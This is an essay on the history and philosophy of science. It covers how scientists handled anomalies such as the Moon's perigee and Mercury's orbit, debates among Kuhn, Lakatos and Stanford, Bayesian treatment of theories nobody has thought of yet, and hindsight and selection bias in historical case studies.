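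By the 1740s, leading mathematicians were seriously considering changes to Newton's law of gravitation. Leonhard Euler, a Swiss mathematician working in Berlin, thought the evidence seemed to "prove invincibly" that the forces in the heavens do not exactly follow it. He had considered the correct explanation and rejected it, writing that the small terms he had neglected were "far from sufficient" to close the gap. On 15 November 1747, Clairaut told a public meeting of the Paris Academy of Sciences that the inverse-square law could not account for the motion of the Moon's perigee, and proposed adding a second term. *The 18th-century battle over lunar motion* (Bodenmann, 2010) recounts that their main rival, Jean le Rond d'Alembert, suggested an additional magnetic force.

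Even the history Kuhn cites for this episode does not support him. Whewell, in *Sequel to the Epoch of Newton*, writes that the anomaly caused "so much disquietude" that Clairaut himself suggested modifying the law. Kuhn would have been right to say that Clairaut's formula won little support. Euler objected that the extra term would be too large for Mercury, which is close to the Sun. The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, comte de Buffon, objected to fitting the law to each new difficulty. According to IMCCE's *Une breve histoire de la mecanique celeste I* (2022), he also argued that a single physical quality must vary according to a single term, so two terms would mean two forces.

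Checking Clairaut's law against gravity at the Earth's surface would have been more convincing than Buffon's metaphysics. *A Letter from the Rev. Patrick Murdocke*, written in 1750, gives the law as 1/x² + a/x⁴, where x is the distance. To supply the missing half of the perigee's motion, the second term must equal about 0.4 per cent of the first at the Moon's distance. The Earth's surface is sixty times closer to the Earth's centre than the Moon is, so the ratio of the second term to the first would be 3,600 times larger there, making the second term about 15 times ordinary gravity. Newton had already shown that the inverse-square law correctly relates the Moon's motion to the fall of objects on Earth, and the new term would have ruined that agreement. Bodenmann gives the extra term as an inverse cube, which would still have added about half of ordinary gravity at the surface.

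Murdocke, a clergyman and Fellow of the Royal Society, also proposed a repair, knowing that he needed a factor of two. He pointed out that the Earth and the Moon both circle their common centre of gravity, and argued that the Sun disturbs both orbits, which nearly doubles the effect. After small corrections, his result for the perigee's monthly advance, a little over three degrees, was within 4 arcseconds of the value in astronomers' tables. But his argument was wrong, because the two orbits have the same shape and turn together at the same rate, so their motions should not be added together.

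Clairaut withdrew his proposal on 17 May 1749, after carrying the approximation further and finding that Newton's law was enough, but at first he kept the method secret. Euler persuaded the St Petersburg academy to offer a prize for deciding whether the Moon's irregularities agree with Newton's theory. As a judge, he read Clairaut's entry in 1751, and it convinced him. He later wrote that if the planets' calculated motions failed to match observation, astronomers could always justify "doubting the correctness of the calculations, rather than the truth of the theory". Le Verrier reasoned in much the same way a century later.

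### Sound and Mercury

Kuhn mentions two other anomalies that physicists tolerated, the speed of sound and the motion of Mercury. Newton derived the speed of sound as √(P/ρ), where P is the air's pressure and ρ its density. In the 1713 edition of the *Principia*, this formula gave 979 feet per second, but the measured speed was 1,142. He explained the difference by supposing that sound passes instantly through the solid particles of air, and that water vapour in the air does not carry it. These two adjustments gave exactly 1,142, but neither was correct.

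Newton had assumed that the temperature of air stays constant when a sound wave squeezes it. But the squeezed air warms up and pushes back harder, so the wave travels faster. In 1816 Laplace published the correction, which multiplies the pressure P in Newton's formula by about 1.4 and raises the calculated speed by 18 per cent. Kuhn stresses that the solution came unexpectedly, from heat experiments done for a very different purpose. Physicists who studied only the mechanics of sound might have gone on making adjustments like Newton's indefinitely.

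Kuhn says that the anomaly in Mercury's orbit led nobody to seriously question Newton's theory and played no part in creating the crisis that led to relativity. He is mostly right about the crisis, which began with problems about light and the ether. But Hall did propose a different exponent for Newton's law of gravitation to explain Mercury's orbit, and Newcomb used it in his tables, though both kept the rest of Newton's physics.

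Scientists tolerated all three anomalies for decades. The perigee anomaly came from a fault in the mathematics, the sound anomaly from an assumption about heat, and the Mercury anomaly from the law of gravity itself. Scientists could not tell which kind of fault an anomaly had from how long they had tolerated it.

### What turns an anomaly into a crisis

Kuhn thinks there is "probably no fully general answer" to what makes scientists decide that an anomaly deserves a concerted effort, but he gives examples. An anomaly may challenge a basic principle, as the failure to detect motion through the ether did for physicists who accepted Maxwell's theory. It may also hinder practical work, as errors in Ptolemy's astronomy hindered calendar reform. Progress elsewhere can make an old anomaly more serious. Chemists had long known that some metals gain weight when heated, although they were supposed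 to be losing phlogiston. This mattered more once chemists used balances routinely, collected the gases and treated weight as a measure of the quantity of matter. An anomaly can also become more serious because it persists, and usually several of these causes combine.

As a crisis develops, more of the field's leading scientists work on the anomaly. Their first attempts follow the framework's rules closely. Later attempts change the theory in small or large ways, and each has some success, but none satisfies everyone. Scientists increasingly call these changes ad hoc and begin to disagree about what the framework is. By the early 1770s, Kuhn writes, there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory as there were chemists studying gases. Some chemists proposed that phlogiston had negative weight, others that particles of fire entered the metal as phlogiston left it. In astronomy,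 correcting Ptolemy's system in one place tended to produce an error in another, and the system's complexity increased much faster than its accuracy.

A crisis can end in three ways. Sometimes the existing framework solves the problem after all. Sometimes even radical ideas fail, and scientists leave the problem to a later generation with better tools. Sometimes a new framework appears, and scientists fight over whether to accept it.

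The table applies Kuhn's signs to his own examples. The practical stakes are those that Kuhn or Bodenmann mention.

| Anomaly | Challenged a basic principle | Practical stakes | Competing repairs | What happened to the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary positions before Copernicus | Not obviously | Calendar, astrology | Many | Replaced |
| Weight gained by heated metals | Yes, by the 1770s | None mentioned | Many | Replaced |
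| No detectable motion through the ether | Yes, after Maxwell | None mentioned | Many | Replaced |
| The Moon's perigee | Yes | Longitude at sea | Several | Kept |
| The speed of sound | No | None mentioned | Few | Kept |
| Mercury's perihelion | Yes | None mentioned | Several | Replaced |

The anomaly in the Moon's perigee shows more of the signs than any other case here. It called the law of gravity into question, and it mattered to navigators, who hoped to find their longitude from the Moon's position. The British Parliament had offered £20,000 for a good enough method. The problem was sixty years old, and between 1747 and 1750 Clairaut, d'Alembert and Murdocke proposed three incompatible repairs. By Kuhn's description this looks like a short crisis, although he presents it as an example of patience. Anyone who concluded from it that Newton's theory was about to fall would have been wrong.

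### Whether anyone can recognise a crisis at the time

Kuhn insists that the signs of a crisis do not depend on whether a revolution follows. The signs he lists are competing versions of the theory, a willingness to try anything, open discontent, and a turn to philosophy and to debates about fundamentals. Someone at the time could check for most of these by counting the versions in print and asking scientists how they felt about their field.

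Some of the testimony Kuhn quotes is better evidence than the rest. Copernicus's comparison of existing astronomy to a monster with mismatched limbs comes from the preface to the book that offered his replacement. Einstein's description of having the ground pulled out from under him comes from an autobiographical essay published in 1949, more than forty years after the events. Pauli's complaint is more useful because he made it in a letter to a friend before he knew how things would turn out. In the months before Werner Heisenberg's new quantum mechanics of 1925, Pauli wrote that physics was terribly confused and "I wish I had been a movie comedian". Less than five months later, he wrote that Heisenberg's work had given him hope again. But Kuhn concedes that such explicit admissions are extremely rare.

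Scientists at the time can therefore recognise a crisis by the confusion in their field, but they cannot tell from the confusion how it will end. Kuhn says that in his examples the breakdown usually came no more than a decade or two before the new theory. This does not help scientists in the middle of a crisis, because Kuhn measures the interval backwards from a theory that nobody has proposed yet. He also found his examples by starting from revolutions, so they can show that crises often come before revolutions, but not how often crises lead to them.

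A theory can also be wrong when its field is not in crisis. Kuhn acknowledges that Lavoisier recorded his doubts about phlogiston in a sealed note in 1772, before the full extent of the trouble in chemistry was apparent. John Watkins, a colleague of Popper's, argued that Newton's theory replaced Kepler's laws of planetary motion when they faced little pressure from anomalies. Mercury's orbit was evidence against Newton's law of gravitation for more than fifty years without causing a crisis.

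### Lakatos's charge of mob psychology

In Kuhn's account, scientists judge a framework together, without a rule for when to abandon it. Lakatos thought this account made science irrational. In 1968 he wrote that Kuhn saw a change of framework as a "mystical conversion" that reason does not govern and only social psychology could explain. Notes for the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science* (2011) also credit Lakatos with the more famous version of the charge, that Kuhn made the choice of theories "a matter of mob psychology". Lakatos warned that if commitment counted for more than evidence, political fanatics could claim the same justification as scientists.

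Kuhn had given him some grounds for this. In the ninth chapter of his book he compares changes of framework to political revolutions, and writes that there is no higher standard than the relevant community's assent. Each side uses its own framework to defend that framework, so its arguments can persuade but not compel the other side to agree.

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn replied that such readings showed "total misunderstanding". He thought scientists do have good reasons for their choices. Hempel's *Scientific Rationality* lists the preferences Kuhn believed scientists share, such as a preference for theories that are simple, fit measurements closely, cover many phenomena and correctly predict new ones. But Kuhn did not think anyone could turn these preferences into precise rules, so he trusted the collective judgement of trained specialists and asked what better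 criterion there could be. In an earlier reply, quoted by Schindler, he denied that scientists may choose any theory they like as long as they agree, because nature does not fit into arbitrary "conceptual boxes".

The Pittsburgh notes call Kuhn's paper deeply flawed and compare his dismay at his critics to that of the police captain in *Casablanca* who is shocked to find gambling in a café. The comparison is a little unfair, because shared preferences rule out many choices even if they don't settle every one, and a jury can reach a reasoned verdict without a formula. But Kuhn's reply does not show that scientists' collective judgement is usually right, and Duhem's appeal to good sense had the same problem.

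Popper attacked Kuhn's account of ordinary research too. He thought Kuhn's normal scientist was a badly taught victim of indoctrination and a danger to civilisation. Schindler answers that scientists can have good reasons to tolerate anomalies, because a framework's successes justify commitment to it while no better framework is available. D'Alembert reasoned this way when he kept the inverse-square law because it had explained other irregularities in the Moon's motion.

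Lakatos was as tolerant of anomalies as Kuhn, but he judged a programme by its record of predictions, which anyone can inspect, while Kuhn left the judgment to specialists.

In 1748, the record of successful predictions was a better guide than specialist opinion. The three leading specialists wrongly doubted that Newton's law of gravity alone could explain the Moon's motion. Yet Newton's theory had correctly predicted that the Earth is flattened at the poles, and Clairaut himself had helped to confirm this on an expedition to Lapland a decade earlier. His new term had explained only the motion of the Moon's perigee, which he had introduced it to explain. Neither guide would have helped with Mercury, because around 1900 most specialists still trusted Newton's law, and its long record of successful predictions gave them good reason to.

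## Theories nobody has thought of yet

Around 1900, an astronomer who wanted to explain Mercury's motion could choose among unseen planets, rings, dust and small changes to Newton's law of gravity. Nobody had yet thought of the correct explanation, general relativity. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists are usually in this position.

### Stanford's argument

Scientists often arrive at a theory by elimination. They list the explanations they can think of, rule out all but one, and believe the one that is left. This works only if the true explanation was on the list. John Stuart Mill saw the danger in the nineteenth century. He wrote that two conflicting hypotheses sometimes fit all the known facts, and that there are "probably a thousand more" that our minds are unfitted to conceive. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford offered historical evidence that this happens regularly.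 His argument is roughly this:

1. Scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory after eliminating the rivals they could think of.
2. In these cases, the evidence they already had supported at least one very different theory about as well. They had not thought of it, and later scientists accepted it.
3. Today's scientists are probably no better at thinking of every serious possibility.
4. So today's best theories probably also have unconceived alternatives, which the present evidence supports about as well.

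In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the subject, Stanford gives the history of mechanics as an example. The evidence people had when they believed Aristotle's theory of motion also supported Descartes's, Newton's and the modern theory, none of which anyone had yet imagined. Later experiments can decide between an accepted theory and one that nobody had thought of, but Stanford expects that scientists will by then be overlooking another. He limits this conclusion to fundamental theories about things people cannot easily observe, and he admits that history gives only fallible evidence for it.

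According to an older argument, most successful theories of the past were false, so present ones probably are too. Defenders of science reply that present theories are far more successful. Stanford's argument is harder to answer this way because it is about scientists. Stanford (2015) points out in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* that better theories do not imply more imaginative theorists.

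Samuel Ruhmkorff's *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* makes the good objection that the historical cases show only that people are bad at noticing alternatives that exist, not that a particular theory has any. Similarly, if a proofreader misses most errors, we can't rely on her when she finds none on a page, but her record doesn't show that the page contains one. This weakens the fourth step, because scientists may have no good reason to think their list is complete without having good reason to think it is incomplete. Even the weaker conclusion matters to anyone who believes a rescue because it is the only explanation left.

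### Darwin's gemmules

Stanford's main cases are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every cell in the body throws off tiny particles, which he called gemmules. They circulate, multiply by dividing, collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring, where they direct growth. This theory, pangenesis, explained why children resemble their parents, how some animals regrow lost limbs (gemmules could gather at the wound) and why a grandparent's features sometimes reappear (gemmules could lie dormant for generations).

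Darwin assumed that a parent's body causes the features of the child's body. On his theory, pangenesis, a mother's nose sheds gemmules that build her daughter's nose. But the two noses might instead have a common cause, hereditary material that the mother inherited and passed on. This explanation is closer to modern genetics, and the family resemblances Darwin knew about supported it just as well. According to Novick and Scholl's *Presume It Not*, Darwin failed to see it as a serious rival even when his cousin Francis Galton proposed such a theory. Darwin publicly called pangenesis provisional, but he told a friend he felt sure that if it was now "stillborn" it would reappear some day.

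Novick and Scholl accept this account of Darwin but deny that it describes his field. The critic George Henry Lewes agreed that pangenesis explained more than any earlier theory and might be a clue to great discoveries, but he objected that nobody had shown that gemmules existed or could do what Darwin needed. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino made the same objection and listed the unknowns. Neither man needed to know the right theory of heredity to see that this one lacked independent evidence. They treated pangenesis as worth pursuing but did not believe it.

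### The comparison nobody could make

In 1859, general relativity met Stanford's conditions for an unconceived alternative to Newton's theory. The two theories give almost identical predictions for most of the solar system, so nearly all the evidence that supported Newton's theory also supported Einstein's. General relativity also accounts for Mercury's extra advance. An astronomer in 1859 could hardly have arrived at it by thinking harder about Mercury, because Einstein built on special relativity, which came out of problems about light and electricity and did not appear until 1905.

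Astronomers could therefore compare unseen matter only with a slightly altered law of gravity or with no explanation at all. Without Newton's theory, they couldn't have calculated the positions of the planets, so another invisible ring or cloud looked reasonable. Seeliger's dust explanation looked much worse on 18 November 1915, because it now had a competitor that gave the right figure with nothing to adjust. Nobody had made a new observation of the dust that day, and his calculations were as good as they had been the day before.

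An unconceived alternative to a theory threatens a rescue only if it would explain the anomaly without the rescuing hypothesis. When Le Verrier predicted Neptune in 1846, Newton's theory was false and nobody had thought of general relativity. But general relativity changes the advance of Uranus's perihelion by only about 0.002 arcseconds per century, while the errors in the planet's predicted position had reached at least 50 arcseconds. An astronomer who had Einstein's theory in 1846 would still have needed Neptune to explain those errors.

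Scientists can also fail to think of the right rescue. For example, Newton's repairs to his formula for the speed of sound were wrong, although his mechanics was not at fault. Someone who suspects that nobody has thought of the true explanation should therefore have less confidence in the proposed rescues, but not necessarily in the theory they protect.

### Belief reserved for unknown theories

A Bayesian can allow for theories nobody has thought of yet by reserving some probability for the claim that every theory proposed so far is false, which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* traces it to Abner Shimony, who wanted scientists to spread their belief over the seriously proposed hypotheses and add new ones as they appeared.

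The probability reserved for unknown theories, called the catch-all, limits how far eliminating rivals can support the best known theory. Suppose a scientist gives the best known theory a probability of 0.4, two rivals 0.1 each, and the catch-all 0.4. If experiments rule out both rivals, the best theory rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.4), or 0.5, and no known rivals are left to eliminate. Ruhmkorff shows that this limit applies to anyone who thinks there is probably an unknown theory at least as plausible as the best known one. They must give the catch-all at least as much probability as the best theory, so elimination alone can never raise that theory much past one half.

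Statisticians have long disagreed about how much probability to reserve for theories nobody has thought of. *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reprints an exchange on this published in 1962. Leonard Savage said that the probability of "something else" is usually "definitely very small", though poorly defined. Dennis Lindley called it ε, the letter mathematicians use for tiny quantities. George Barnard replied that ε "may be anything up to 1" and that the choice of letter had emotional significance.

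Barnard also raised a harder problem. A Bayesian updating on a coin toss needs the probability of heads under each hypothesis, and nobody can say what it is under "something else". The table shows how much this matters for Mercury, assuming that under the known explanations the anomaly had a 1 in 20 chance of being the size it was, since unseen matter could have had almost any mass. Each entry is the probability that all the known explanations are wrong, given the anomaly's size.

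| Belief reserved beforehand | Unknown theories give the anomaly a 1 in 20 chance | A 1 in 2 chance | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 17% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 91% | 95% |

General relativity would have belonged in the last column if anyone had known of it. But the reserve also covers countless theories that give Mercury no extra advance at all, and an astronomer in 1900 had no way to average over them. She might have been almost certain that the answer was on the list, or almost certain that it was not, depending on two numbers she could not estimate.

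Scientists cannot safely ignore the possibility that the right theory is one nobody has thought of, even if they give it a very small probability. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, imagine an urn filled according to one of 26 recipes. Under recipe A, every ball has an A on it except for one Z among 10¹⁵ balls. Recipes B to Y work the same way with their own letters, and under recipe Z every ball is a Z. Recipe A starts with a probability of about one half and recipe Z with about 1 in 67 million. If someone draws a Z, recipe Z becomes almost certain. A statistician who had left out recipe Z as negligible would still give recipe A a probability of about one half, when the correct figure is below one in a million.

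Fitelson and Thomason conclude that one can safely ignore unknown theories only if one is certain that none of them explains the evidence, or if some known theory makes the evidence reasonably probable. They add that many examples of ignoring unknown theories when neither condition holds come from Bayesian treatments of Duhem's problem. This is a fair warning about calculations like Dorling's, because a serious anomaly is a result that the known theories made improbable.

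One could set the reserve, the probability held back for theories nobody has thought of, by counting how often scientists' lists of theories turned out to be incomplete, but the count depends on which fields one includes and on how different two theories must be to count as two. There is also no agreement about how to adjust the probabilities when someone proposes a new theory. The philosopher John Earman distinguishes taking the new theory's probability out of the reserve from reassigning every probability. Ruhmkorff points out that the discovery might be a reason to enlarge the reserve, because it shows that scientists had been missing something. He tentatively concludes that optimists and pessimists can both be rational within a wide range.

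### Larger and better organised science

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber replied to Stanford that a scientific community may explore possibilities that no individual would. Modern communities are much larger and better connected than Darwin's, so they may overlook fewer theories. In *Realism and the absence of rivals*, Finnur Dellsén likewise argues that the chance of a serious unknown rival depends on social and historical facts, including how scientific communities are structured.

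Stanford answers that the same changes have made science more cautious. Gentlemen amateurs could follow any idea they liked, but professional scientists depend on their colleagues' approval. Since the Second World War, many have had to win that approval before starting a project. At the US National Institutes of Health, the median age at which researchers with a PhD won their first major grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Scientists under 40 received more than half of the competitive awards in 1980 but less than 17 per cent in 2003. Stanford also cites an experiment in which reviewers read invented studies and rated those of conventional treatments above equally strong ones of unorthodox treatments.

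These figures are good evidence that funders favour established researchers, but weaker evidence that scientists now think of fewer theories. An older applicant may have more original ideas than a younger one. Stanford concedes that these pressures are hard to weigh against the advantages of size.

In Mercury's case, the number of people working on the problem mattered less than the ideas available to them. Dozens more astronomers in 1880 would probably have proposed more rings and clouds of matter. Once special relativity existed, Poincaré, Nordström and Einstein all worked on new theories of gravity within ten years. A field may therefore explore its options thoroughly and still lack an idea that has to come from outside it.

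### Causes that scientists can test directly

Novick and Scholl think some fields are much less exposed to Stanford's problem because they do not rely on elimination alone. They argue that biologists want independent evidence that a proposed cause exists and can produce the effect before they ask whether it was responsible in a given case.

Their main example is DNA. In the 1940s Oswald Avery's group found that DNA extracted from one strain of bacteria could give another strain a new heritable trait. Sceptics suspected that traces of protein caused the change. The extract still worked after the researchers reduced its protein to no more than 0.02 per cent, but it stopped working when they added an enzyme that destroys DNA. Doubters could still propose an unusual protein that was active in minute amounts, but further experiments could look for such a contaminant, and the range of possible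 unknown explanations had become much narrower.

Neptune passed the same tests once Galle had seen it and astronomers had worked out its mass from its moon's orbit. No planet inside Mercury's orbit passed even the first test. Astronomers could see some of Seeliger's dust, and enough of it would have moved Mercury's perihelion. But nobody had independent evidence that the inner cloud was dense enough, and the dust was not responsible for the anomaly. Novick and Scholl accept that claims about responsibility remain open to unconceived alternatives, since an unknown cause may produce the same effect.

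Their standard works best where scientists can isolate a cause and change it. General relativity attributes the advance of Mercury's perihelion to the nature of gravity, which nobody can isolate or remove, so fundamental physics may have to rely more than biology does on ruling out rival theories. Ruhmkorff adds that nobody has a reliable way to tell which fields are at risk from theories not yet thought of. Scientists' confidence that they have covered the options is no guide, because the scientists Stanford studied were confident too.

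### When a long search finds no rival

If able people have looked hard for another explanation and found none, perhaps there are few to find. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that under plausible assumptions such a failure should raise confidence that the existing theory fits all observations, past and future. This is a weaker claim than that the theory is true. They mainly assume that the more alternatives there are, the less likely a search is to fail and the less likely the existing theory is to fit all observations. The result holds even for someone who suspects that the number of alternatives is infinite, as long as she is not certain that it is.

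How much a failed search for alternatives supports a theory depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have few alternatives or many, with a 90 per cent chance of being right if there are few and 20 per cent if there are many. Its overall chance of being right is then 55 per cent. If scientists are good at this kind of problem, they might find nothing 90 per cent of the time when there are few alternatives and 10 per cent of the time when there are many. Finding nothing then raises the theory's chance to 83 per cent. If the problem is too hard for them, they might find nothing every time when there are few alternatives and 90 per cent of the time when there are many. Finding nothing then raises the theory's chance only to 57 per cent.

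Scientists rarely know whether a problem is beyond them. If it is equally likely to be beyond them or not, the failed search for alternatives raises the theory's chance from 55 to 66 per cent, but it also raises the chance that the problem is beyond them from 50 to 66 per cent. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and that different scientists will assign different probabilities. Tushar Menon objected that the argument has a significant effect only with implausible starting probabilities. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that a successful research field can justify the starting probabilities the argument needs.

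Dawid and colleagues suggest using a field's record to judge whether a new theory has undiscovered alternatives. If similar theories have often gone on to predict correctly, there were probably few alternatives to them, and so perhaps to the new one. Particle physicists relied on the lack of alternatives when they trusted the Higgs mechanism for decades before experiments found the particle. But the same reasoning would have misled astronomers about Mercury. By 1900 no altered law of gravity had won general acceptance, and Newton's theory had an outstanding record. The search for a better law had failed because the problem was too hard to solve before 1905.

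How hard scientists have looked for alternatives also matters. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) warns that if arguments of this kind lead scientists to explore fewer rivals, the favoured theory will be harder to test. This would also weaken the arguments themselves, because an unfunded search for rivals is almost certain to find none.

### What an incomplete list still allows

Scientists can compare the explanations they have even if there are others nobody has thought of, as Barnard pointed out to Savage. Evidence can favour one hypothesis over another by two to one whatever the probability of "something else". But without knowing that probability, scientists cannot work out the odds on either hypothesis against "the rest of the universe". An astronomer in 1910 could say that dust explained Mercury's motion better than a single planet did, without knowing whether either explanation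 was right.

Scientists can also reject a rescue without knowing every possible alternative theory. The eclipse photographs counted against Vulcan because a large enough planet should have appeared on them, and no undiscovered theory of gravity could have changed that. Likewise, Lewes could see that gemmules lacked independent support. Stanford's argument is therefore a much greater obstacle to endorsing a rescue early than to criticising one.

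Endorsing a rescue can still be secure if scientists detect the proposed object and measure its effect, as they did with Neptune. Until then, a rescue supported mainly by the fact that nobody can think of anything better deserves only modest confidence. An astronomer in 1910 who favoured Seeliger's dust could have justified giving it a 30 per cent chance of being right, but hardly a 95 per cent chance.

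## Hindsight and selection in the textbook cases

Philosophers study most of the standard examples long after they ended, and often because they ended clearly. Knowing how a case ended can change how people judge it. Anyone who now says that an astronomer in 1910 should have given Seeliger's dust only a modest chance of causing Mercury's extra motion already knows that it did not. Choosing cases for their endings can also make the collection misleading.

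### Judging a case whose ending is known

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes three experiments on it with students in Israel. In the first, students read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know well, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and used the passage to estimate the probability of each of four outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of these groups.

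| Outcome of the war | Average probability from students who read no ending | Average probability from students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times using four events, which gave 24 comparisons like those in the table. In all 24, students thought an outcome was more likely if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

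The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each fact in the passage had mattered. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read no ending gave it 4.28, those who read of a Gurkha victory 4.11, and those who read of a British victory 5.78. The ending affects which facts look like early warning signs, which is a problem for anyone looking for them in old cases.

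Fischhoff accepts that a student who learns that the British won may have good reason to think a British victory was more likely than the passage suggested. If the Gurkhas had won two of four wars just like this one, news of another Gurkha victory would justify rating their chances above 50 per cent. But in his second experiment he asked 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing the ending, and in his third he asked 94 others to guess the answers of students who did not know it. Knowing the ending should have made no difference to either task, yet it raised the average probability by 9.2 points in the second experiment and 8.7 in the third.

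A modern reader of the Vulcan story is in much the same position as these students. It now seems obvious that the lack of sightings by regular observers of the Sun should have counted heavily in 1859. If astronomers had later found the planet, the same reader might think that the success with Neptune should have counted more. The best protection against hindsight is a record from the time. Le Verrier himself raised the lack of sightings as an objection in 1859, so the objection does not depend on hindsight, although the weight we give it might.

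### Whether the experiments hold up

In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff tested whether scientific results also seem more predictable in hindsight. All the participants read how some experiments were designed. One group then learned the results, while the other considered them only as possibilities. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) reports that people who knew the results found them less surprising and thought a repeat of the experiment was more likely to give the same result. Asking people to explain how the opposite result could have happened reduced the bias but did not remove it.

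Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely repeated two classic studies, Slovic and Fischhoff's with 608 people and Fischhoff's second experiment with 890. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations in the first and an effect of 0.60 in the second. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.40 means that the average person who knew the results showed more of the bias than about 66 per cent of those who did not know them.

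But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public list of replications, also records a failed attempt from 2024, but its description is so similar that this may be the same study.

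Munnich and colleagues found little hindsight bias among 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. They suggest that asking everyone to explain how each study could have come out differently may have removed the bias. Their experiments cannot confirm this, because they included no comparison group without this task.

Hindsight bias is probably real, since *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's review, reports that researchers have found it in many experiments and real-world settings. But its size seems to vary a great deal between studies. None of these experiments measured its effect on historians who have known for decades how a case ended.

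### Which rescues people remember

A chemist who blames a strange result on a leak, fails to find one and moves on to another project will probably publish nothing. Historians can find the case of Vulcan much more easily because a famous astronomer proposed the planet and others searched for it for decades. In a later essay, *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, Fischhoff quotes the historian E. H. Carr's remark that history is mostly "a record of what people did, not of what they failed to do".

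Philosophers then choose from the cases that historians have recorded. Kuhn began with revolutions, and Dorling chose an anomaly that Newton's theory survived. Le Verrier proposed two planets, and only one exists. That makes them an attractive pair to compare, but they differ in so many ways that philosophers can use them to support almost any theory of good rescues.

Suppose someone compares one failed rescue with one successful one, using a list of 20 possible warning signs. Each sign is present in half of all rescues and is unrelated to whether they succeed. Any one sign has a 1 in 4 chance of being present in the failure and absent from the success, so about five of the 20 will seem to separate the two cases perfectly. With five failures and five successes, the chance for each sign falls to 1 in 1,024, and the chance that any of the 20 will fit all ten cases is only 2 per cent.

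Fischhoff compares an explanation that fits past events too closely to a suit cut for one man in one pose, which will not fit anyone else, or even the same man once he breathes out. He also describes Londoners who developed elaborate theories of where German bombers were aiming during the Second World War, although the bombs had fallen almost exactly at random across the city.

### An invented sample of 100 rescues

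In a hypothetical set of 100 rescues, 40 succeeded and 60 failed, and a leading scientist ridiculed half of each group when they were first proposed. Ridicule would be useless as a warning sign here, because the failure rate was 60 per cent among both the ridiculed rescues and the rest.

If historians remember successes better than failures but choose cases without regard to ridicule, ridicule will still look useless as a predictor. Suppose they write about 20 of the 40 successful rescues and 6 of the 60 failed ones. Their readers will think that 77 per cent of rescues succeed, when the true figure is 40 per cent. But half of the remembered successes and half of the remembered failures met with ridicule, so readers will not mistake ridicule for a sign of failure.

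A problem arises when ridicule also affects which rescues historians remember. A rescue that a great scientist mocked and that later collapsed makes a satisfying story, as does a discovery that nobody mocked. Suppose historians cover 40 per cent of the rescues that fit either story and 10 per cent of the others.

| | All: succeeded | All: failed | Share that failed | Remembered: succeeded | Remembered: failed | Share that failed |
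|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridiculed | 20 | 30 | 60% | 2 | 12 | 86% |
| Not ridiculed | 20 | 30 | 60% | 8 | 3 | 27% |

Among the 25 remembered cases, ridicule looks like an excellent warning sign. All 25 are real and accurately reported, but historians who prefer stories of vindicated outsiders and of experts who were all wrong together would remember different cases. If they wrote about 40 per cent of the cases that fit those stories and 10 per cent of the rest, the percentages would swap, and ridicule would look like a sign of success.

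People can make a similar mistake with a complete record. Fischhoff's essay reports that when people judge whether two things go together, they attend mostly to cases where both occurred, such as rain after cloud seeding. A critic could list all 30 ridiculed rescues that failed, and the list would seem like overwhelming evidence that ridicule predicts failure. To see that it is no evidence, she would also need to know how many ridiculed rescues succeeded, and how many other rescues failed and succeeded.

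### What case studies can support

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether historical cases can support a general theory of science. Schindler's *Beyond footnotes* discusses a dilemma that Joseph Pitt posed in 2001. If a philosopher picks a case because it illustrates her view, the case may not support the view. If she starts from the case instead, Pitt thinks "it is unreasonable to generalize from one case or even two or three". Thomas Nickles complained that case studies can be too much like the Bible, in which a patient reader can find support for almost anything.

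Schindler replies that philosophers can correct one another. Referees and critics who dislike a thesis will look for flaws in its examples and offer their own. His example is the theory that heat is a substance called caloric. Stathis Psillos argued that its supporters had not relied on caloric being real when they made their successful predictions, but closer study of the history showed that they had. This is a good answer to the charge that individual philosophers cherry-pick, but it helps less with the invented sample, because the critics would be choosing from the same 25 remembered cases as everyone else.

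Philosophers' theories may also affect how they describe the facts. Kuhn thought history was "interpretative throughout" and wanted historians to write it. Lakatos gave him reason for concern by once suggesting that philosophers tell a tidied-up story in the text and put what really happened in the footnotes. He later called this an unsuccessful joke, but he had done it at least once, when discussing William Prout's theory that the atomic weights of all elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. In the main text, Lakatos wrote that Prout knew chlorine's weight was 35.5 and kept his theory anyway, but he admitted in a footnote that Prout believed the figure was 36.

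Schindler considers this distortion minor. It matters more when the question is what scientists could tell at the time. A chemist who believes chlorine's atomic weight is 36 has no anomaly to explain, so he can't be an example of someone who sensibly ignored one.

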